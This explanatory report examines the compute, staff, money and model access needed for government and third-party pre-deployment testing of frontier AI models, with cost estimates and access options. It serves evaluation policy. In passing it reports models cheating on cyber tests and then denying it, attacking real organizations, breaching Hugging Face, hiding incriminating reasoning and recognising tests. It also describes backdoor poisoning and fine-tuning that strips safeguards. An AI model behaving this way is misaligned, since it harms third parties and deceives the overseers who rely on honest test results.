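# Who should supply the compute and talent for government and third-party testing of frontier AI models

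## What testing a frontier AI model requires

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before a frontier model is released to the public, its developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator, tests what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves when it works alone. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, look for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what protections.

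Frontier AI models are difficult for outsiders to test because the developer holds nearly everything a test needs: the model, the computers that run it and the people who know it best. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. They can test on a scale that outsiders would struggle to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a September 2026 model, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. Governments have much less knowledge and access. The think tank IFP notes that developers keep much of their knowledge secret for competitive reasons, and that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks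 after its release.

Several kinds of outside evaluator try to close this gap. The main US government tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can evaluate them itself. Outside government, the nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would covertly work against its developer's intentions. Commercial evaluators include Gray Swan, which makes automated tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and worked with OpenAI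 on tests of GPT-6 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan also publishes evaluations that it says it funds itself.

Every test of a frontier AI model needs the same four resources: model access, computing, people and money. Model access is what an evaluator may do with the model, from sending it prompts to inspecting or retraining its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Computing means the machines that run the model and the systems it acts on during a test. The people needed are engineers, security specialists and subject experts, who design the tests and interpret the results. Money pays for the other three, but it can't buy model access if the developer keeps the weights private and refuses to grant it.

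### From access to report

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is a good example because two outside evaluators described their work on it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model for biological misuse, and UK AISI had it attack a simulated company network.

Testing begins with an agreement on which versions of the model the evaluator gets, and for how long. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives 26 October as the date its access began. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model. Some had the full safeguards of the public product, another ran without the biological classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), and one had no biological safeguards at all. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, the model refused every request with full safeguards on, so an evaluator with access only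 to the public product would have seen nothing wrong. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported the fault, and OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every time.

The next stage, building or choosing the tasks, mostly takes people. UK AISI spent five months building its network, Zero Energy, and left out the planted attack route that its earlier tests had contained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first try. This casts doubt on IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs, which assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major updates, so that engineers can move to other work after the first wave. If the hardest test a government body can build is beaten within the year,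 building tasks looks more like permanent work. Tests may also need updating to stay realistic, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a newer model may easily recognise as artificial a test setting that seemed real to the previous generation.

A secure testing environment requires compute and security engineers. It must keep a model being tested for hacking from reaching real systems, and keep outsiders from reaching the model, especially a version without safeguards. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI's own tests. OpenAI's precautions illustrate the level of security needed. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company introduced stricter isolation, encrypted its saved copies of Astra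 and began monitoring every run in which the model could use tools, with staff on call to stop a run. An evaluator that holds such a model on its own machines has to take similar precautions.

Running the model uses inference compute, the computing a trained model needs to produce its output. Developers price it in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Evaluators repeat each task because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. UK AISI made 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra, all successful. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, so 12 runs at that price would cost roughly $2,000. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, or about $146,000 for five months. The comparison is rough, since it applies an American figure to a British team and counts only one builder, but people cost far more than tokens on this test.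 Tokens could account for more of the total where tasks run longer or evaluators try many more set-ups.

Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability, and it consists mainly of trying more set-ups. This takes both people and computing, because an engineer has to build each new set-up and the evaluator has to pay for the tokens to try it. Results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. An evaluator who stops early for lack of resources will underestimate what the model can do. Even after 12 successes in 12 attempts, UK AISI presented its results as the minimum the model could do.

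Then someone has to read the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did, because a score alone can mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. A low score can also mislead if the question was faulty. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written-out reasoning to sort out such cases. That reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's tests found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Reading transcripts takes skilled people, and evaluators increasingly need other evidence too.

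The last stage is writing the report, which requires staff time and, to make it public, the freedom to publish. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. A public summary followed on 2 December. The assessment took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI had time to act on the interim findings.

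### Providing, paying and controlling

Who provides these resources, who pays for them and who controls their use are separate questions that can have different answers, but arguments about who should supply them often conflate the three. Suppose a government tester runs its tasks on free tokens from the developer. The developer provides the computing, because the model runs on machines it owns or rents, and also pays for it. The two share control. The tester picks the tasks and decides how to use its allowance, while the developer sets the size of the allowance and can end it. Unless the terms prevent this, the developer can also see the prompts and so learn what the test contains.

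If the government bought the same tokens at the list price, the cost would move to taxpayers, and the tester could make as many attempts as its budget allowed. The developer would still provide the computing, though, and might still see the prompts. A tester that ran the weights on its own machines would provide, pay for and control the computing, and would depend on the developer only for the weights.

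In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and time with the responsible researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This is generous, but developers can limit such access or drop an evaluator altogether, as the Associated Press pointed out in a story that ran as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

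A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes nearly the reverse for the US government's classified tests. Developers would provide access to the model. Federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit or university-run institutes that work for government sponsors, would provide the staff and secure computing. The Defense Department would pay, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would make the final decision. The Federation argues that these centres have no stake in the outcome because developers do not fund them, but concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

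### How US government testers get access

CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements with five developers, not including Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A spokesperson said that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and shared research. They also allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some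 of them on models that were still unreleased.

President Trump opened a second route, for testing hacking ability only, with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end at this limited release, which may come well before the public one. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The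 order rules out mandatory licensing. It also relies on existing appropriations, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for work such as the benchmark.

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, judging by SecureBio's 18 days, but far too little time to build another Zero Energy. The tasks, staff and secure machines therefore have to be in place before the 30 days begin.

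There has been no public sign since May that the five agreements have been revised, and in mid-November MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, still described the order as voluntary, with the same 30-day limit. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for the order's tests, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, also voluntary, promising audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) gives its terms.

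CAISI looks less settled than it did in May. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others expect the closer tie to make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it money.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. But the bill would also let a developer release a model if the government failed to finish its review in time, so a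 shortage of testers or computing could lead to models being released before their reviews are complete.

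## Estimating how much computing a test needs

Most tests of a frontier model need only inference compute. Multiplying five numbers gives the cost:

*cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × configurations tested*

A configuration is one version of the model in one set-up. The price must blend the prices of input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes), because developers charge more for output. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

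An illustrative test of hacking ability might have 50 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. The 500 attempts would use 25 billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at a blended price of $5 per million. If the developer supplies three versions of the model and the evaluator tests each in three set-ups, the nine configurations would cost about $1.1 million in total. A test of biological misuse would need its own tasks and budget.

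### Why testing costs more than it used to

Models now work for hours on a single task, so each attempt uses far more tokens than before. *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) reports that the makers of SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, capped each run at $4, which bought hundreds of thousands of tokens. By 2026, UK AISI had hacking tasks that took up to 50 million tokens.

UK AISI's 2026 research briefing *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of the institute's own hacking tasks. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time or somewhat more slowly, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. The institute's round figures rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour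 task and billions for a one-week task, so the relation is only a rough guide.

Evaluators also need many attempts to catch a rare success. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, a test with 10 attempts has a 60% chance of missing the ability. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Measuring reliability also takes repeated runs. Hugging Face cites an agent whose score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. It also describes a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs and would need roughly $320,000 to run every test eight times.

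Elicitation requires testing a model in more set-ups, and some cost far more than others. One group spent $22,000 trying different set-ups on identical tasks and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Paying more doesn't reliably improve results, so an evaluator can't pick the best set-up by price. In a test of web browsing, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

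Agent tests often have fewer than 100 tasks, compared with 14,000 questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but they are harder to shrink. Researchers could cut the computing for some older question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction Hugging Face found was a factor of 2 to 3.5. It came from keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, which would be a poor choice for a test of dangerous abilities, where the hardest tasks matter most.

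### Which number matters most

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the cost, so the number that can vary most matters most. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they are in the $1.1 million example.

| Number changed | Value in the example | Lower value | Cost | Higher value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 25 | $563,000 | 100 | $2.25 million |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 1 | $113,000 | 20 | $2.25 million |
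| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 2.5 million | $56,000 | 1 billion | $22.5 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 | $225,000 | $10 | $2.25 million |
| Configurations | 9 | 1 | $125,000 | 18 | $2.25 million |

Tokens per attempt can vary by a factor of 400 between tests. UK AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in its earlier estimates of hacking ability. In a test by the research institute Epoch AI, which asks models to rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used as many as 1 billion tokens.

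The example probably overstates the cost of routine tasks because it assumes that every attempt uses its full 50 million tokens, which cost $250. UK AISI tested models under the same limit, and its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Many runs probably ended early. Developers also tend to charge less for text the model has recently processed, and an agent rereads its own history at every step. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside UK AISI's, limited each run to 1,000 steps, and some of its harder tasks cost close to $100 per run. Harder tests on newer models can cost even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168.

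### What a small budget misses

Cutting tokens per attempt is also the easiest way to save money, but UK AISI's research shows the danger of doing so. The main study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also included UK AISI's results from two hacking tests. One has 71 small tasks in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a network.

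Each model made at least five attempts at every task. Token limits were 5 to 30 million on the five non-hacking sets, 50 million on the small hacking tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary so the model could continue. Models could submit an answer, learn whether it was right and try again. On the five non-hacking sets, the researchers also repeated the tests without this feedback.

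All ten models that UK AISI ran on the small hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A larger token budget also increases the length of task a model seems able to handle. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For models released over the previous year, progress looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A budget large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

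Testers have no obvious point at which to stop spending. In UK AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, which would double the cost in the $1.1 million example.

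Larger token budgets help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained from raising budgets well above the levels typical in published tests. In mathematics the gain was about 12 percentage points, though the test had only 12 problems and there were large differences between models. On one set of software tasks, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. On medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added only about 0.3 points. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

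Even in hacking, a bigger token budget helps only if the model can use it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often reached its token limit on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, but hardly did better when the limit was much higher. It may have been spending tokens without getting closer to a solution. UK AISI and Irregular saw large gains from bigger budgets mainly in models released from November 2025 onwards, and smaller gains in older models. Evaluators therefore need to test each new model at several budgets.

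### What one mathematics test cost

Epoch AI published unusually detailed costs for FrontierMath Erdős, a test it released on 1 September 2026. The test consists of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none.

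At $300 per attempt, one model's run should cost at most $20,400. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it spent over $220,000, and the number of conjectures solved rose from two to five. Two of the three new solutions came in only one of three attempts, and the third cost $405 in one successful attempt and $1,384 in another.

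Much of the money went on failed attempts. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures without solving any of them. A failed attempt can use up its whole allowance, whereas a successful one ends as soon as the model finds the answer. The harder a test is for a model, the closer the average attempt comes to using the full allowance, so evaluators testing near the limit of a model's ability should budget for all of it.

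The evaluator may also not know the model's prices. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch AI tested it, so the software counted spending at the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. About 65 of the 68 attempts reached the limit, so the official run must have cost more than $35,000 at the real prices, well above the reported figure. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores by excluding a solution that had cost more than $300. Anyone paying for a pre-deployment evaluation can face the same problem and should budget a margin for it.

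A nonprofit would struggle to spend this much on many tests. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The Erdős attempts cost more than a third of that, and they covered one subject and mostly one model.

The official score also soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. This doesn't show how much the computing helped, because OpenAI may have used a stronger model as well as more computing.

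### Ways to spend less

Evaluators can save computing by no longer repeating a task once its result is clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that does this automatically. In trials it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the conclusions. Those figures come from a design with 200 items and 10 repeats of each, according to *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method. But UK AISI tried the tool on public sets of questions and writing tasks, not on agents that work for hours, and says that smaller tests will save less. The tool is also designed to be cautious about stopping when a model almost never succeeds, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

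Another way is to try every set-up with a small token budget and rerun only the best with a large one. In the example, running all nine set-ups with 5 million tokens per attempt would cost $112,500. Rerunning the best with 50 million would add $125,000, bringing the total to about $240,000, roughly a fifth of the original cost. However, the best set-up at 5 million tokens may not be the best at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues saw this with software tasks, where ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was large. A few longer runs with the runners-up would reduce this risk.

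Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone trying to save money. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may have to go well past it, because a model may be able to do more with a larger budget. UK AISI is instead trying to identify the point where a larger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

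### Tests that need the evaluator's own processors

Some tests need processors that the evaluator controls, whether it owns or rents them. The cost then depends on the number of processors, the hours they run and the price per hour. The simplest case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A hosting company may sell access to the model by the token, but an evaluator that wants to change the model or keep its tasks private has to run it on machines it controls.

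Running a test on processors billed by the hour need not cost more than paying token fees. HELM is a broad set of language tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Hugging Face reports that running it on one model cost between $85 and $10,926 in token fees, while open models needed 540 to 4,200 processor-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the price Hugging Face assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, those hours would cost about $1,350 to $10,500. The 2022 tests were short, though, and today's agent tests would take far longer.

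Retraining can reveal abilities that a model hides or refuses to use. The evaluator trains the model further, for example on answers to questions it would normally refuse, to find out what someone with a stolen copy could do with it. This takes more memory than running the model, because the computer also has to store the information it uses to adjust the weights. Each retrained model also has to be tested, which adds a configuration to the formula. If the developer doesn't share the weights, it has to do the retraining itself or offer a service that lets the evaluator do it.

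Paying for tokens is also not enough to study a model's internals. Researchers record the numbers that pass between the model's layers and look for patterns, such as a sign that the model recognises a test. Ordinary paid access returns only the model's output, so the evaluator needs either the weights and processors to run them, or special access through which the developer provides the internal data.

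Keeping a large model's weights loaded requires reserving processors even when they are idle. For example, reserving 64 H100 chips for 30 days takes 46,080 processor-hours, which cost about $115,000 at $2.50 an hour. That is close to the cost of one configuration in the hacking example. A frontier model may need more chips, and developers rarely publish how many they use.

A test can also need processors when the model stays with the developer. In RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, the model gets eight hours on up to six H100s for each of seven tasks, often to train other models. One pass through all seven costs between $140 and $840 in processor time. The evaluator provides the processors but doesn't need the model's weights, because it reaches the model through an ordinary connection.

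### Whether 8% is enough

IFP's planning rule for CAISI sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and contracts and grants at another 10%. Under this rule, the full budget of $84 million would include about $71 million for staff and overhead and $5.7 million for computing. The computing money would pay for about five test campaigns like the $1.1 million example.

How much testing a budget buys depends heavily on the cost per attempt. The example has 4,500 attempts across its nine configurations, and the table shows what they would cost at the assumed $250 each and at per-attempt costs from real tests.

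| Basis for the cost | Cost per attempt | Cost of 4,500 attempts | Campaigns for $5.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run in UK AISI's tests with a 50-million-token limit | $10 | $45,000 | about 125 |
| Median run on Zero Energy | $168 | $756,000 | 7 |
| Illustrative example | $250 | $1.1 million | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra's failed Erdős attempts | about $560 | $2.5 million | 2 |

IFP's figure looks sufficient for routine tests of every important model and thorough tests of a few, but not for thorough tests of every frontier release. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so five campaigns a year would cover one model from each, in one subject. But OpenAI alone released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. IFP also wants CAISI to test Chinese and open-weight models, and for some of that work CAISI would have to pay for processors as well as tokens. Free tokens from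 developers could make up part of the shortfall, but they have their own problems.

The number of models and subjects tested is a better basis for this estimate than a percentage of staff costs, because tokens per attempt can double in a year when the payroll barely changes. If CAISI tested 12 releases a year in three subjects, trying all nine configurations briefly and running only the best in full, the 36 campaigns would cost about $8.6 million, or 12% of IFP's staff and overhead costs. Running all nine in full each time would cost about $40 million, or 57%.

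## Choosing whose computers run the test

An evaluator can run a test through the developer's ordinary paid service, on the developer's systems with special access, on rented commercial cloud machines, on a public supercomputer or in a secure government facility. The choice affects which models the evaluator can test, how closely it can examine them and how much of the test the developer can see.

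Most leading frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, so they run only where the developer permits. A government that owned enough processors to run GPT-6.2 Astra would still have to ask OpenAI for the weights. Public processors alone therefore don't make a test of a closed model independent.

An evaluator can still make part of a test independent by running the simulated network or other system that the agent acts on, while the model stays with the developer.

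### The developer's ordinary paid service

An evaluator can start most quickly, often the same day, by opening a customer account and paying the list price per token. The evaluator can then send prompts to any released model and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this access, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. A customer account suits tests of a released product's safeguards, since the evaluator gets what a customer gets.

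Customer access to a released model comes too late to inform the decision to release it. The product's safeguards can also hide what the model could do without them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on customer requests may keep an evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable result.

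When a test runs on the developer's own service, the developer can read the prompts, close the account or change the model partway through. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) recommend legal protection for evaluators against losing their accounts, and suggest technical checks to stop a developer from swapping the audited model for another.

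### The developer's systems with special access

Special access lets an evaluator test a model before release, often with some safeguards off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Most outside evaluators still get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why evaluators who can only prompt a model may miss problems. They can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and have to guess which ones matter, so they may never find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An evaluator who can see inside the model can search more efficiently, by calculating which small changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to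 think of them. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal state directly, or retrain the model. In studies the paper cites, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid models' safety training.

Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. With prompts alone, an evaluator can only collect cases in which the model didn't pander. If the evaluator trains a program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal state, and the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat conservatives and liberals differently, although methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

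Deeper access could also reduce the amount of computing a test needs. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token can estimate some behaviours directly, without sampling many answers. This would be most useful for short answers, because an agent that works for hours makes so many choices that the evaluator would still have to run it repeatedly.

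The developer can allow all of this without handing over the weights. It can let evaluators send in code that runs on the model and returns the results, or invite them to work at its offices. Casper and colleagues compare the second option to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) still described on-site evaluation as preferred but not yet feasible. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, which can cover source code and training data, suggest that at least one developer has become more open to deep access.

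Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities, or carry know-how from one company to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. Both papers recommend confidentiality agreements and tight limits on what each evaluator can access.

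Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers deeper access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model, or one whose release depends on the test results, might require full access to its internals.

Special access takes longer to arrange than a customer account. The tokens may be free, but both sides spend staff time on legal agreements and security. The developer also decides how long the access lasts. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's three working weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of that. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time also has a drawback,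 because the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

A developer that runs the model can normally see the test, but a secure enclave could prevent this. An enclave is a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved and produces certificates to prove it. Beers and Toner describe a trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which UK AISI couldn't see the model's weights and Anthropic couldn't see the test questions. Anthropic did see the code that fed the questions to the model, and either side could refuse a computation. The test ran in under two hours.

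The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had real secrets to protect. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved but expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. A year later, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

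### Rented commercial cloud

Renting processors suits tests of open-weight models because the evaluator can inspect, alter and retrain the model without asking its developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists such research among the benefits of open release, along with a larger pool of people who can check a developer's claims.

An evaluator that rents chips from a cloud company pays about $2.50 per chip per hour, on the earlier assumption, and can start as soon as the company has chips free. Renting makes most sense for short tests, because the evaluator can stop paying when the test ends.

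Renting a cloud machine doesn't give the evaluator a closed model's weights. Microsoft's cloud, for example, has let customers retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only through remote access to the model. The cloud company can also limit or end the service, and it may have an interest in the results. Google and Microsoft both rent out processors and have agreements for CAISI to test their models, so an evaluator could be renting from a company whose model it is testing.

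### A public supercomputer

The UK has gone furthest in giving a government tester access to public computing. In November 2023 it tripled its investment in the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, to £300 million. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of UK AISI, priority access to the resource.

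The largest of these machines, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. It opened in July 2025, less than two years after work on it began.

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further than priority access by guaranteeing UK AISI dedicated computing capacity, which the institute allocates itself. This capacity is for work that includes evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses. The government also committed over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

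AISI now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but that figure is the value of machines it shares with others. Isambard-AI alone has served about 1,000 projects. The priority access comes with no stated number of processors or hours, and the industry body techUK said the plan for allocating computing needed more detail.

Even so, a guaranteed share is valuable because demand for the machine is high. The first open call for projects lasted a few weeks and drew enough demand to fill Isambard-AI for a year, according to TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*. A tester with a few weeks before a model's release couldn't wait in that queue.

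ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that researchers use the machine for free, so taxpayers bear the cost. The £225 million investment comes to about 94p per processor-hour over five years of constant use, before running costs. Rented processors cost more per hour, but the 94p figure depends on keeping the machine busy. A tester that bought its own processors and used them one week in four would pay four times as much for each hour of use.

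The published examples of UK AISI's work on Isambard-AI are research projects. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two. In the first, UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model during training. About 250 were enough, almost regardless of the model's size.

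UK AISI worked with Geodesic Research, which trained models from scratch on invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on text about badly behaved AI became more prone to deception and power-seeking. Text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when it made up only 0.1% of the training data.

Both projects required control over a model's training, which a developer's paid service doesn't offer. Neither tested a closed frontier model before release. The UK's experience therefore shows that public computing can support independent safety research, but provides little evidence on whether public computing makes pre-deployment evaluations more independent.

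Public processors can still help with those evaluations:

- **Testing open-weight models.** AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of open models show what anyone can now download, but can't reveal what the newest closed model can do.
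- **Building tests.** An evaluator can try out its tasks on an open model before a closed one arrives, so that it doesn't spend its limited access fixing faults. It can also develop attacks this way. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from an open model and worked on the closed ones too.
- **Grading.** An open model on public processors can search long transcripts for cheating or dangerous behaviour and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers. The developer then doesn't learn how the evaluator scores its model.

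Public processors can also run a closed model if the developer agrees to put the weights on them, but the site must then be secure enough to hold those weights.

### A secure government facility

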